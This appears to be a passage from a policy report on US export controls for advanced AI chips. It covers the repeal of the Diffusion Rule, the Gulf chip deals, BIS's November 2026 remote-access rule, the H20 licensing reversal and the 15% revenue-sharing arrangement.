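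Carnegie preferred to keep the tiers and fix them. It proposed adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the European Union, including Poland and Portugal, to the favoured group, telling other countries that they could earn promotion, and raising India's cap. American cloud companies would still have had to keep most of their computing power in the United States, but Carnegie would have dropped the 7% limit on any one second-tier country because it thought the limit added little to security. Shell companies could have exploited the licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year, so Carnegie wanted to cut it to about 300, then double it each year for three years as chips improved.

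A stricter option was to restrict exports to every country and try to keep a monopoly on advanced AI. Carnegie expected this to slow American companies, because they needed electricity in places like Canada, Norway and Australia and would lose foreign cloud customers. Washington might also have lost help with other controls. Japan and the Netherlands make much of the equipment that chip factories need, and if they stopped restricting sales to China, Chinese chipmakers could catch up much faster.

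The administration could also repeal the rule without replacing it, which would please exporters and save officials a great deal of work. But smuggling through Southeast Asia would continue, and Carnegie expected any crackdown on particular countries to move the trade elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America. Something similar had happened after the United States imposed controls on parts of the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023.

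The remaining option was to bargain country by country, offering chips in exchange for lower tariffs, higher military spending or an end to investment in China. Carnegie saw some value in this, particularly in the Gulf, where it wanted the United States to demand that governments stop investing in Chinese AI and chip companies. Its main objection was that dozens of such negotiations would overwhelm the State and Commerce Departments. The Biden administration had spent months on Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42 and still failed to reach a broader agreement with the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Overstretched officials might trade advanced chips for soybean purchases, or leave exporters waiting for licences that nobody had time to process.

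Carnegie's objection to bargaining is strongest if every country needs a deal before it can buy chips. The administration avoided that problem by letting most countries buy freely and negotiating mainly with those that already needed licences, including the Gulf states.

### The Gulf agreements

President Trump was in Saudi Arabia when BIS announced the repeal. That day Nvidia said it would sell several hundred thousand of its most advanced chips over five years to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The first delivery would be 18,000 Blackwell chips. Two days later, in Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus, which G42 would build and American companies would help operate.

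The UAE deal was potentially much larger. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The White House said that in return the UAE would invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE and strengthen its protections against diversion.

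G42's share of the 500,000 chips a year, 100,000, is a better figure to compare with the Diffusion Rule than the full total, because approved American cloud companies' chips would not have counted towards the rule's cap of about 50,000 H100s over three years. At the B300's total processing performance (TPP) of 60,000, G42's share comes to 6 billion TPP a year. Under the Diffusion Rule, a single Emirati company could have accumulated 5.064 billion TPP by 2027, and only if BIS had approved it. G42 would therefore have received more in one year than the Biden rule would have let it accumulate in three.

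The licences that followed were smaller. Microsoft said that in September 2025 it obtained permission to ship chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s to the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. For each company:

35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP, or about 133,000 H100s

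That is about a third more than the Diffusion Rule's quota for an approved company at the end of 2025, and less than half of the 2027 quota. The volumes announced in May 2025 were far above those in the Biden rule, but the November licences were roughly in line with it. The bigger change was in method, because the Biden administration had published quotas and security conditions that any company could try to meet, while the Trump administration negotiated access alongside investment pledges.

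AI chip exports to the Gulf states had required licences since 2023, and the administration kept that requirement. If it had opened sales to all but the embargoed countries, it would have had much less to offer the Gulf states.

### Eighteen months of uncertainty

For most other countries, non-enforcement in effect largely restored the position before January 2025. But the Diffusion Rule had moved some existing controls to a different part of the export regulations, and companies were unsure whether BIS had suspended those too.

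The most important licence requirement covered Chinese companies abroad. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country, wherever the company operated. The Diffusion Rule included this requirement in its worldwide framework. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, some exporters wondered whether they could now sell to a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary.

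BIS took more than a year to answer. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. BIS also said that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised companies to investigate who ultimately owned their customers and to consider reporting past mistakes.

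BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore still pay a data centre for access to chips that Nvidia could not legally ship to that company, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### The control on remote access

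BIS filed the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its title, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to its main new control. Data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country now need a licence for their advanced chips. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is there. BIS drew the line at 12 million TPP:

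- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 chips
- B300: 12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so three racks of B300s are enough to cross the line.

BIS regulates what happens to the chips rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. Anyone who ships chips to a data centre, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know that the data centre will serve Chinese-owned companies above the threshold. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. A data centre that starts such a service after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export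 restrictions".

The November 2026 rule goes much further than the May 2025 guidance on Chinese model training. Officials no longer have to show that anyone knew a model had a military purpose. They can compare the amount of computing power with a fixed number, which is easier to check and harder for a customer to disguise.

The threshold is low for a rule about training advanced models. At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. But a company can train a useful model with much less computation. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, the basis for R1, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the same training would take 760 H100s about five months. A cluster of that size can also run a finished model for many customers,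 and BIS wanted to control running models as well as training them.

To stop providers from dividing one large service between several buildings, BIS adds together "linked" data centres that share work and data as a single system. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators check whether their sites count as linked and consider whether to separate the computing power they sell to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. Such separation could let a Chinese company rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers. The company would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it could run copies of a finished model at each site.

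BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on social media, because it judged that they do not pose the same threat. This could matter a lot to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which had planned to lease several hundred megawatts of computing capacity in Malaysia. A cluster of 760 H100s uses only about one megawatt. Some of ByteDance's capacity may serve TikTok's recommendations and some may serve language models, and the same chips can do both. Officials will need a way to tell what the chips are doing to keep the exemption from undermining much of the control.

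BIS will review applications case by case, which makes the written policy more lenient for renting the strongest chips than for buying them. A Chinese company that applies to buy B300s faces a presumption of denial, but a data centre that wants to rent them to the same company does not. Officials may still refuse most applications.

BIS described the control as a "logical extension" of the existing ban on unlicensed sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. That describes its purpose reasonably well, since a company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. But companies had relied for years on BIS's statements that renting was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's new claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements "significant but contestable".

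### Five countries and an American exemption

BIS also introduced a licence requirement for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the country requirement, so an American cloud company can send chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but needs one if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance.

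This changes which companies have an advantage. Under the Diffusion Rule, Oracle's planned investment in Malaysia might have exceeded the 7% limit. Now Oracle can build there without that limit, while YTL, Nvidia's Malaysian partner, needs a licence, as would a French or Japanese cloud company. Under the Diffusion Rule, French and Japanese companies could have applied for the same advance approval as American ones, so on this point the new rule is stricter for companies from allied countries.

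BIS also closed some ways of getting AI chips made through other countries. Factories and packaging companies must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has US approval. The new rule gives them fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence. A Chinese company that sets up a design office in Malaysia will therefore find it harder to have a chip made in Taiwan.

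### What changed from the three tiers

BIS removed the worldwide licence requirement and most of the related provisions. It kept the exception that lets private manufacturers receive chips for development and assembly. It also kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, which it uses to control chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia. The table compares the January 2025 rule with the rules after November 2026.

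| | January 2025 rule | After November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where exports need a licence | All, with exceptions | Embargoed countries, Macau, others controlled since 2023, and the five new ones |
| Britain, Japan and other top-tier partners | Unlimited chips for top-tier companies | No country licence |
| India, Poland and Switzerland | Cap of about 50,000 H100s each, plus quotas for approved companies | No country licence or cap |
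| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | Same cap as India | Licence, except for US-headquartered companies |
| Saudi Arabia and the UAE | Same cap as India | Licence, but no published cap |
| American cloud companies | At least 50% of AI computing power at home, and at most 7% in any second-tier country | No location limits |
| Chinese-owned companies buying chips abroad | Licence | Licence |
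| Chinese-owned companies renting chips abroad | Restrictions mainly on training the most advanced models | Licence above 12 million TPP, for training or running models |
| Weights of closed models | Licence above 10^26 training operations | No specific control |

The Biden administration had tried to limit where anyone could build very large clusters. The Trump administration largely gave that up and concentrated on who uses them. An Indian company can now buy 200,000 H100s and train whatever it likes, provided it does not rent too many of them to Chinese customers or pass them on. If the main danger is that China obtains American computing power, the new rule is better targeted. But it protects much less against the theft of a powerful model from a poorly guarded data centre in a friendly country, which was one of the central concerns behind the original rule.

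Yet BIS justified the new rule in much the same way as the January 2025 rule. It warned that advanced models could help countries of concern to develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms and spread disinformation. The vocabulary had changed, because an executive order had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. Since BIS had cited the same dangers to justify worldwide caps, which the narrower new rule dropped, those dangers cannot explain on their own why the policy changed.

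### Diversion risk and political timing

Diversion is the most promising candidate for an indicator in the November rule, because BIS singled out the five countries over the risk of it. BIS called that risk "higher-than-normal" in its summary and "unacceptable" in its background section. The summary does not define a normal level, and adding countries is left to the Secretary's judgement. A government that wanted to get off the list would need to know which measure to improve.

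Carnegie had anticipated some of these choices. In May 2025 it wrote that the administration seemed ready to impose controls on Malaysia and Thailand, which it described as smuggling hotspots, and it named Latin America as a place where smuggling might move next. The inclusion of Brazil fits that prediction, although it does not show that smugglers had moved there. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the export regulations, so it expected smuggling to move again.

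Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, passed Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed. Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. According to Newsweek, a Justice Department official said in December that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or Nvidia.

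Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal, but work on it had begun earlier than that phrase might suggest. Wiley Rein described the rule as "long-awaited", as did The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which reported before the rule was published that officials were completing it. The rule's length, 132 pages, also suggests earlier work. The order of events doesn't show whether the scandal affected the rule's date or some of its contents, or whether the two simply coincided.

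BIS published the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. This procedure is routine in export controls, although Johnson notes that agencies often reserve it for emergencies. The Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule the same way, so the procedure is not evidence of a rushed response. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments.

The rule's authorship was more unusual. BIS (2026) stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had directed the work and written the text. BIS normally writes export controls itself, and it will have to process the licences under this one. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS did not explain in the release why the other two bodies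 took over. It may have named them to give them credit or to distance itself from their work. Either way, the reasons printed in the rule may not be the ones that mattered most to those who decided on it.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years and that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale" to it. If he was right about the timing, the loophole was already open in May 2025, when BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule and addressed remote access only through guidance.

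## The H20: blocked in April 2025, released in July

A month before the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, it tightened controls on China. On 9 April 2025 officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. In July they promised to grant the licences, and in August they asked for a share of the revenue. The H20 itself had not changed, so the reversal must have come from a change elsewhere, perhaps in China's chip industry, the trade talks or Washington.

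### The April letters

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April, the company needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these countries. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. Officials told Nvidia that the requirement addressed the risk that the chips might be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China. On 14 April they added that it would last "for the indefinite future".

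AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025). A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed that the new requirements covered the H20, the MI308 and their equivalents (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). The spokesperson cited the president's directive to protect "our national and economic security" and did not elaborate.

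Both companies prepared for the licence requirement to act as a ban, though it was not formally one. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20s it had already made or committed to buy, and AMD expected charges of up to $800 million. These estimates covered stock they might be unable to sell, but not lost sales. Nvidia (2025) reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in its results for the quarter. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the requirement took effect, could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

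The timing of the April restriction suggests that Nvidia could not get whatever it wanted from the White House. Jensen Huang had recently attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club. According to AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge*, the administration reportedly paused its plans to restrict the H20 after the dinner. NPR reported the pause on 9 April, the same day that officials told Nvidia about the licence requirement. On 14 April Nvidia said it planned to build up to $500 billion worth of AI servers in the United States, and that day it learned that the requirement would last indefinitely. If the dinner and the investment were meant to save the H20, they did not work in April.

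### Why officials worried about a weak chip

The H20 is slow at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running them (inference). BIS wrote the 2023 limits mainly to restrict training. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that the controls had overlooked the growing importance of inference.

By early 2025 developers relied on inference to build models, whereas it had previously mattered mostly after a model was finished. They ran existing models to generate training data and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the ones that worked. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also improve their answers by doing more computation for each question. A company with many inference chips can therefore build better models as well as serve more customers.

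*The H20 Problem*, an Institute for Progress paper published on the day of Nvidia's announcement, made the fullest case for a block. It relied on SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate that the H20 outperformed the H100 by about 20% at inference. It also highlighted reported orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for at least $16 billion of H20s, or 1.33 million chips at roughly $12,000 each. China already had about one million.

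How much computing power that order represents depends on the measure:

- By TPP: 1.33 million × 2,400 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 200,000 H100s
- By memory bandwidth: 1.33 million × 4.0 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.6 million H100s

The eightfold gap between the two numbers explains much of the disagreement about the H20, though neither is a forecast of real performance. People who called the chip obsolete were thinking of the first measure, and those who wanted to block it, the second.

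The government's stated reason was narrower than the case about inference. Since 2022 exporters had needed a licence for many otherwise uncontrolled chips if they knew that the chips would go into a Chinese supercomputer. The export regulations define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 200 petaflops at single precision (200,000 trillion calculations per second on 32-bit numbers), or 100 at double precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. The Institute for Progress credited each H20 with 74 trillion calculations per second, so the threshold is:

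200,000 ÷ 74 ≈ 2,700 chips

It estimated that 2,700 H20s would fit in about 15,000 cubic feet, including the aisles between the racks. To avoid building a supercomputer, the three buyers would have had to split their order among nearly 500 separate clusters. Companies rarely do that, because large clusters train models more efficiently.

The Institute for Progress also thought that Tencent had probably already exceeded the threshold. Tencent had indicated that it used H20s to train Hunyuan-Large. With fewer than 2,700 chips, the training would have taken four to nine months, whereas DeepSeek trained a model of similar size in under two months, so Tencent probably had a bigger cluster.

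This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the figure of 74 trillion is the H20's speed in TF32, a format that occupies 32 bits but keeps fewer digits than ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20's speed is 44 trillion, which raises the threshold to about 4,550 chips. A cluster just below that size could have trained Hunyuan-Large in roughly two to five months, which is not implausible. The argument from the size of the order is stronger, since the buyers would still have needed about 290 clusters to stay within the rule.

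The April block was more plausibly based on an indicator than most of the decisions so far. The supercomputer threshold was already in the regulations, anyone could calculate how many H20s would reach it, and Chinese orders had jumped since DeepSeek's success in January. But the government did not publish evidence that any buyer had built a supercomputer that met the threshold, and it required a licence for every H20, including those in orders far too small to build one.

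### Three months of trade talks

The United States blocked the H20 during a trade war with China. On 4 April, China had responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside motors and weapons. China supplies about 90% of the world's rare earths. Shipments stopped while exporters applied for licences, and Gordon describes factories in the United States and Europe halting production as a result.

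American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May and agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days. The truce did not settle the dispute over exports, and by late May the United States had blocked sales to China of chip-design software, aircraft parts and some chemicals. Engineers cannot lay out a modern chip without this software, and most of it comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which all depend on American technology.

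The two sides met again in London on 9 and 10 June. The US then announced that it would lift certain export controls in return for easier access to rare earths. The Commerce Department removed the licence requirement for design software on 2 July, according to S&P Global (2025). China's ability to design chips, or to misuse them, can hardly have changed much in the roughly six weeks the restriction lasted, so the trade deal is enough to explain why it was lifted.

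Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statements about whether the H20 was part of the trade negotiations with China seem to conflict. After the London talks, members of Congress asked him whether the administration planned to relax its controls on advanced chips. He replied that it had "done just the opposite", citing the H20 block, and denied that the London agreement was a quid pro quo. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* reports both this testimony and his 15 July comment to Bloomberg Television that the H20 was "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

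Huang had met Trump in Washington earlier in July and then travelled to Beijing. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it that the licences would be granted. Kurtenbach's *Nvidia gets $5.5 billion carve-out from Trump to sell AI chips* (2025) reported that Huang repeated the news on Chinese state television. AMD received similar assurances about the MI308, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025).

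Bessent's testimony in June was misleading if the negotiators had already conceded the H20 in London. If they had not, the decision to release it came the following month, and Huang's meeting with Trump is the obvious event in between. It is also possible that the talks made the H20 available as a concession and Huang persuaded Trump to make it. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of "appeasing" Huang and brought up the dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, thinks that critics are too quick to attribute the release to lobbying and that there is a respectable argument for exporting inference chips. Lobbying alone also does not explain why Huang failed in April and succeeded in July, but the trade talks could.

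### What officials said about the reversal

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's main argument was that selling the H20 would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* reports his 15 July interview with CNBC, in which he called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip. He said China was "more than capable" of building its own, so the United States should stay "one step ahead of what they can build". This is the usual diffusion argument. It explains why an official might want to sell the H20, but it doesn't explain why officials changed their minds, because the same argument was available in April when Lutnick's own department imposed the block.

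Lutnick also described the resumption of sales as part of wider negotiations that included securing supplies of rare earths, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia, AMD Reportedly Agree to Pay 15% of China Chip Sales*. Bessent's remark about a negotiating chip amounts to the same explanation. Asked again whether there had been a quid pro quo, he called the H20 part of "a mosaic" in which each side had things the other wanted. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, agreed that it was "all part of the overall trade negotiation".

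But Bessent gave another reason in the same interview. He said the government would approve the licences if it judged that Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers "already have an equivalent chip", and he suggested that they did. In that case, blocking the H20 would only cost Nvidia sales and push customers towards Chinese suppliers.

Of these explanations, only the claim about Huawei depends on something measurable. Testing it requires two measurements, the first of which is each chip's quality. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's TPP, so Bessent had a point if he was thinking of training. But the 910C has about 20% less memory bandwidth than the H20 and reportedly runs models at only about 60% of the H100's speed. If the H20 runs them 20% faster than the H100, it is about twice as fast as the 910C at the task Chinese companies mainly wanted it for.

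In June, Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Even if each of those chips could fully replace an H20, they would have filled only about 15% of the reported H20 orders, and Huawei had other customers to supply.

The export regulations include a test called foreign availability, which requires the Secretary of Commerce to find that a comparable product is available from a non-American source in "sufficient quantities" to make the control ineffective. Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke only of "a judgment" that an equivalent chip existed. Based on Kessler's figure, the H20 would probably not have met the test.

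Huawei's chips also did not change in any obvious way between April and July. The Institute for Progress had already compared the 910C with the H20 in April, and BIS issued its warning about Ascend chips in May. Bessent made his comparison the day after Nvidia announced that it would get its licences, so it was not a condition set in advance that Huawei then met.

### Which explanations fit together

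The two trade explanations are consistent with each other and with the argument about dependence. A negotiator who thinks selling the H20 is good for America would gladly accept rare earths in return. In that case, though, the April block was either a mistake or a way to create something to trade, and the supercomputer risk was not the real reason for it. Officials may instead have feared that risk in April but later decided that a shortage of magnets was worse. The public statements do not show which of these is true.

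The argument about Huawei is harder to reconcile with the others. If China could already make as many equivalent chips as it needed, permission to buy the H20 was worth little to Beijing, and the US would have gained little by offering it in negotiations. Lutnick's plan to stay one step ahead also fails if the H20 is only as good as Huawei's product, unless Nvidia's software gives it the lead.

All three arguments could hold if Huawei's chips were good enough but too scarce. Chinese companies would then want the H20 for its volume, and the offer would have value in a negotiation. But the H20s would then add to China's computing power instead of replacing chips it could have made, which is the main objection of the sale's opponents.

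Officials also described the H20 differently as the policy changed. In June, when Bessent wanted to show that the administration was tough, he called it "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end". In July, Sacks called it "heavily deprecated". By August, officials were saying that selling it did not compromise national security, without addressing the earlier concern about its use in supercomputers.

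The trade talks best explain the timing. They account for the controls on design software, which officials imposed and removed within weeks, and for Washington's release of the H20 when it did. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American security controls part of trade negotiations and had "finally succeeded". He also asked why allies should keep restricting their own sales to China, such as those of chipmaking equipment, if Washington would trade such restrictions away.

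### Moolenaar's letter

Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, had supported the April block. On 18 July he wrote to Lutnick to object to the reversal (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He said that the H20 had helped DeepSeek develop R1 and that Chinese companies appeared to be using the chip in supercomputers. The administration had named supercomputer use as a risk in April.

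Moolenaar objected mainly to officials calling the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip, because that ranks it against chips that China cannot buy. He wanted to compare it with what Chinese companies could get at home "at a relevant scale". He set Kessler's estimate of 200,000 Huawei chips against the more than 14 million AI chips that he expected American companies to deploy in 2025. The 14 million figure is a rough guide at best, because it counts strong and weak chips alike. But the Huawei estimate was awkward for the administration to dispute, because it came from the official in charge of export controls.

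Moolenaar overstated the H20's advantage when he wrote that it "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could make, which is fair for inference but wrong for raw processing power. His stronger argument was that Nvidia could produce far more chips than Huawei, so a block would not simply move Chinese orders to a domestic supplier.

Moolenaar also challenged the administration's argument for having the world build on American chips. He pointed out that Chinese developers could use those chips to train models and give them away, as DeepSeek had done, so that other countries would end up running Chinese AI on American hardware. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the chips or the models matter more. Nvidia earns money from the chips whoever makes the model, while the model's developer decides how it answers questions and what it refuses to do.

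Moolenaar and Lutnick largely agreed on the principle for setting the limit. Moolenaar proposed a limit slightly above the best chip that China could make, which would rise as Chinese chips improved. Lutnick wanted to sell chips one step ahead of China's own. They disagreed about whether the H20 met that description. A published comparison of Chinese and American chips, by quality and by volume, might have narrowed the dispute.

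Moolenaar asked for a briefing by 8 August. He wanted to know how many H20s Nvidia would export and to whom, whether BIS would apply a presumption of denial or case-by-case review, and how it would keep the chips from the Chinese military. He also asked for "an assessment of what has changed since the decision to ban H20s".

The administration publicly answered its critics with the arguments about dependence, Huawei and trade, and Nvidia made similar ones. Huang said that every civilian AI model should run best on American technology. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, the company said it followed the government's rules and warned that America "cannot repeat 5G", a reference to the mobile networks in which Huawei had become a leading supplier. These arguments are about competition over many years and do not address Moolenaar's question about what had changed since April.

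Democrats objected too. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, called the reversal "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position. Warren complained that American start-ups and universities were waiting months for chips while Nvidia prepared to supply China. The Institute for Progress had argued in April that Nvidia could sell everything TSMC made for it, so each H20 took up factory capacity that could have produced a better chip for an American buyer. That argument applies to new production but not to H20s already in Nvidia's warehouses. After the April block, TSMC's capacity had gone to other products, and Nvidia told Chinese customers that it could not quickly make more H20s.

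### The 15 percent arrangement

On 10 August, two days after Moolenaar's deadline, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025) reported that the companies would pay the government 15% of their revenue from Chinese sales of the H20 and MI308 in return for export licences. Trump confirmed the deal the next day and said that he had first asked for 20%, according to Fortune (2025). He also said that he might allow a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by 30% to 50%.

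The earlier explanations gave no reason for a payment. If the H20 was harmless, the companies needed no special terms, and if it could help China build supercomputers, giving the government 15% of the price would not change that. Ray Wang, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, saw the share as an addition to the trade deal and an "opportunity to raise government revenue". Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries. Krishnamoorthi worried that it signalled to China and American allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Moolenaar objected to the incentive it created, because a government that earns money from each licence has a reason to grant more.

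The arrangement also had two legal problems. First, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. A company had to agree to pay the 15% to get the licence, which makes the payment hard to distinguish from such a fee, though officials could say it was a condition of selling rather than a charge for handling the paperwork.

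The other problem is that the US Constitution prohibits taxes and duties on goods exported from any state. As Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* noted, a court would have to decide whether a share of revenue counts as an export tax. The Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* suggests that it might. The government had charged shippers a harbour maintenance fee of 0.125% of the value of their cargo. The court held that the fee could not be applied to exports, because the value of the cargo did not reflect how much the ship used the harbour. A 15% share of revenue looks even less like a fee for a service.

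The best defence was that the companies had agreed to pay. A judge might question how voluntary that was, since they could not sell without a licence, but someone would first have to sue. Nvidia and AMD were the natural plaintiffs, and both wanted to stay on good terms with the officials who decided their licence applications.

The government did little to clarify the terms in August. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August that officials had begun reviewing applications in late July and had since licensed some Chinese customers. Officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia had shipped nothing under the licences. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia later warned investors in a filing that a request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits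 and help competitors that did not have to pay.

Kress thought Nvidia could sell between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s to China in the following quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. A 15% share would have given the US government $300 million to $750 million. But Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold few. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, from its annual report for the year to January 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licences at about $60 million. The government's share of that would be $9 million. Between May and July, Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China.

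AMD did better. BNN Bloomberg's *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax* (2025) reports that in early December its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had licences for some MI308s and was prepared to pay the 15% if it shipped them. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, 15% of which would be about $59 million. It also reversed about $360 million of the charges it had taken for unsold chips, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year.

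For the H200, the government collects money through a 25% import tariff instead. The tariff applies when Nvidia brings the chips into the United States for inspection, which it must do before sending them to China. The Constitution's ban on export taxes does not cover import duties, although this one applies to chips that are only passing through the country.

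## The programme to export a full American AI stack

On 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia announced that it would be able to sell the H20 in China again, the White House published its AI Action Plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 the same day, directing the Commerce Department to help American companies export complete AI systems, from chips to applications. The aim was to win customers who might otherwise choose Chinese suppliers.

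### The Action Plan

The White House wanted to sell the full range of American AI technology, from chips to technical standards, to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The White House argued that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" because allies would turn to rivals (WorldECR, 2025). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the plan as a marked change from the Biden administration's focus on restriction, and thought the Gulf agreements and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule had foreshadowed it.

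Under the plan, the White House also wanted to keep advanced computing power from adversaries and persuade allies to adopt matching export controls. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on exporting the stack just before one on "Enforcing, Expanding, and Aligning Export Controls".

The "unforced error" is a prediction about how allies would behave, and Trump gave no numbers in the order to support it. He wanted to reduce "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", but he did not say how large that dependence was or name China.

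### What a package must contain

Trump listed the stack's five layers in his order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department added rules on ownership the following April in its call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026). Many of these rules refer to "countries of concern", a term that Congress defined in a 2026 defence act and that includes China.

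| Layer | Contents | Main rule on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | At least 51% US content expected |
| Data | Data pipelines and labelling | No member from, or controlled by, a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with an exception for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection for models and systems | Same as for data |
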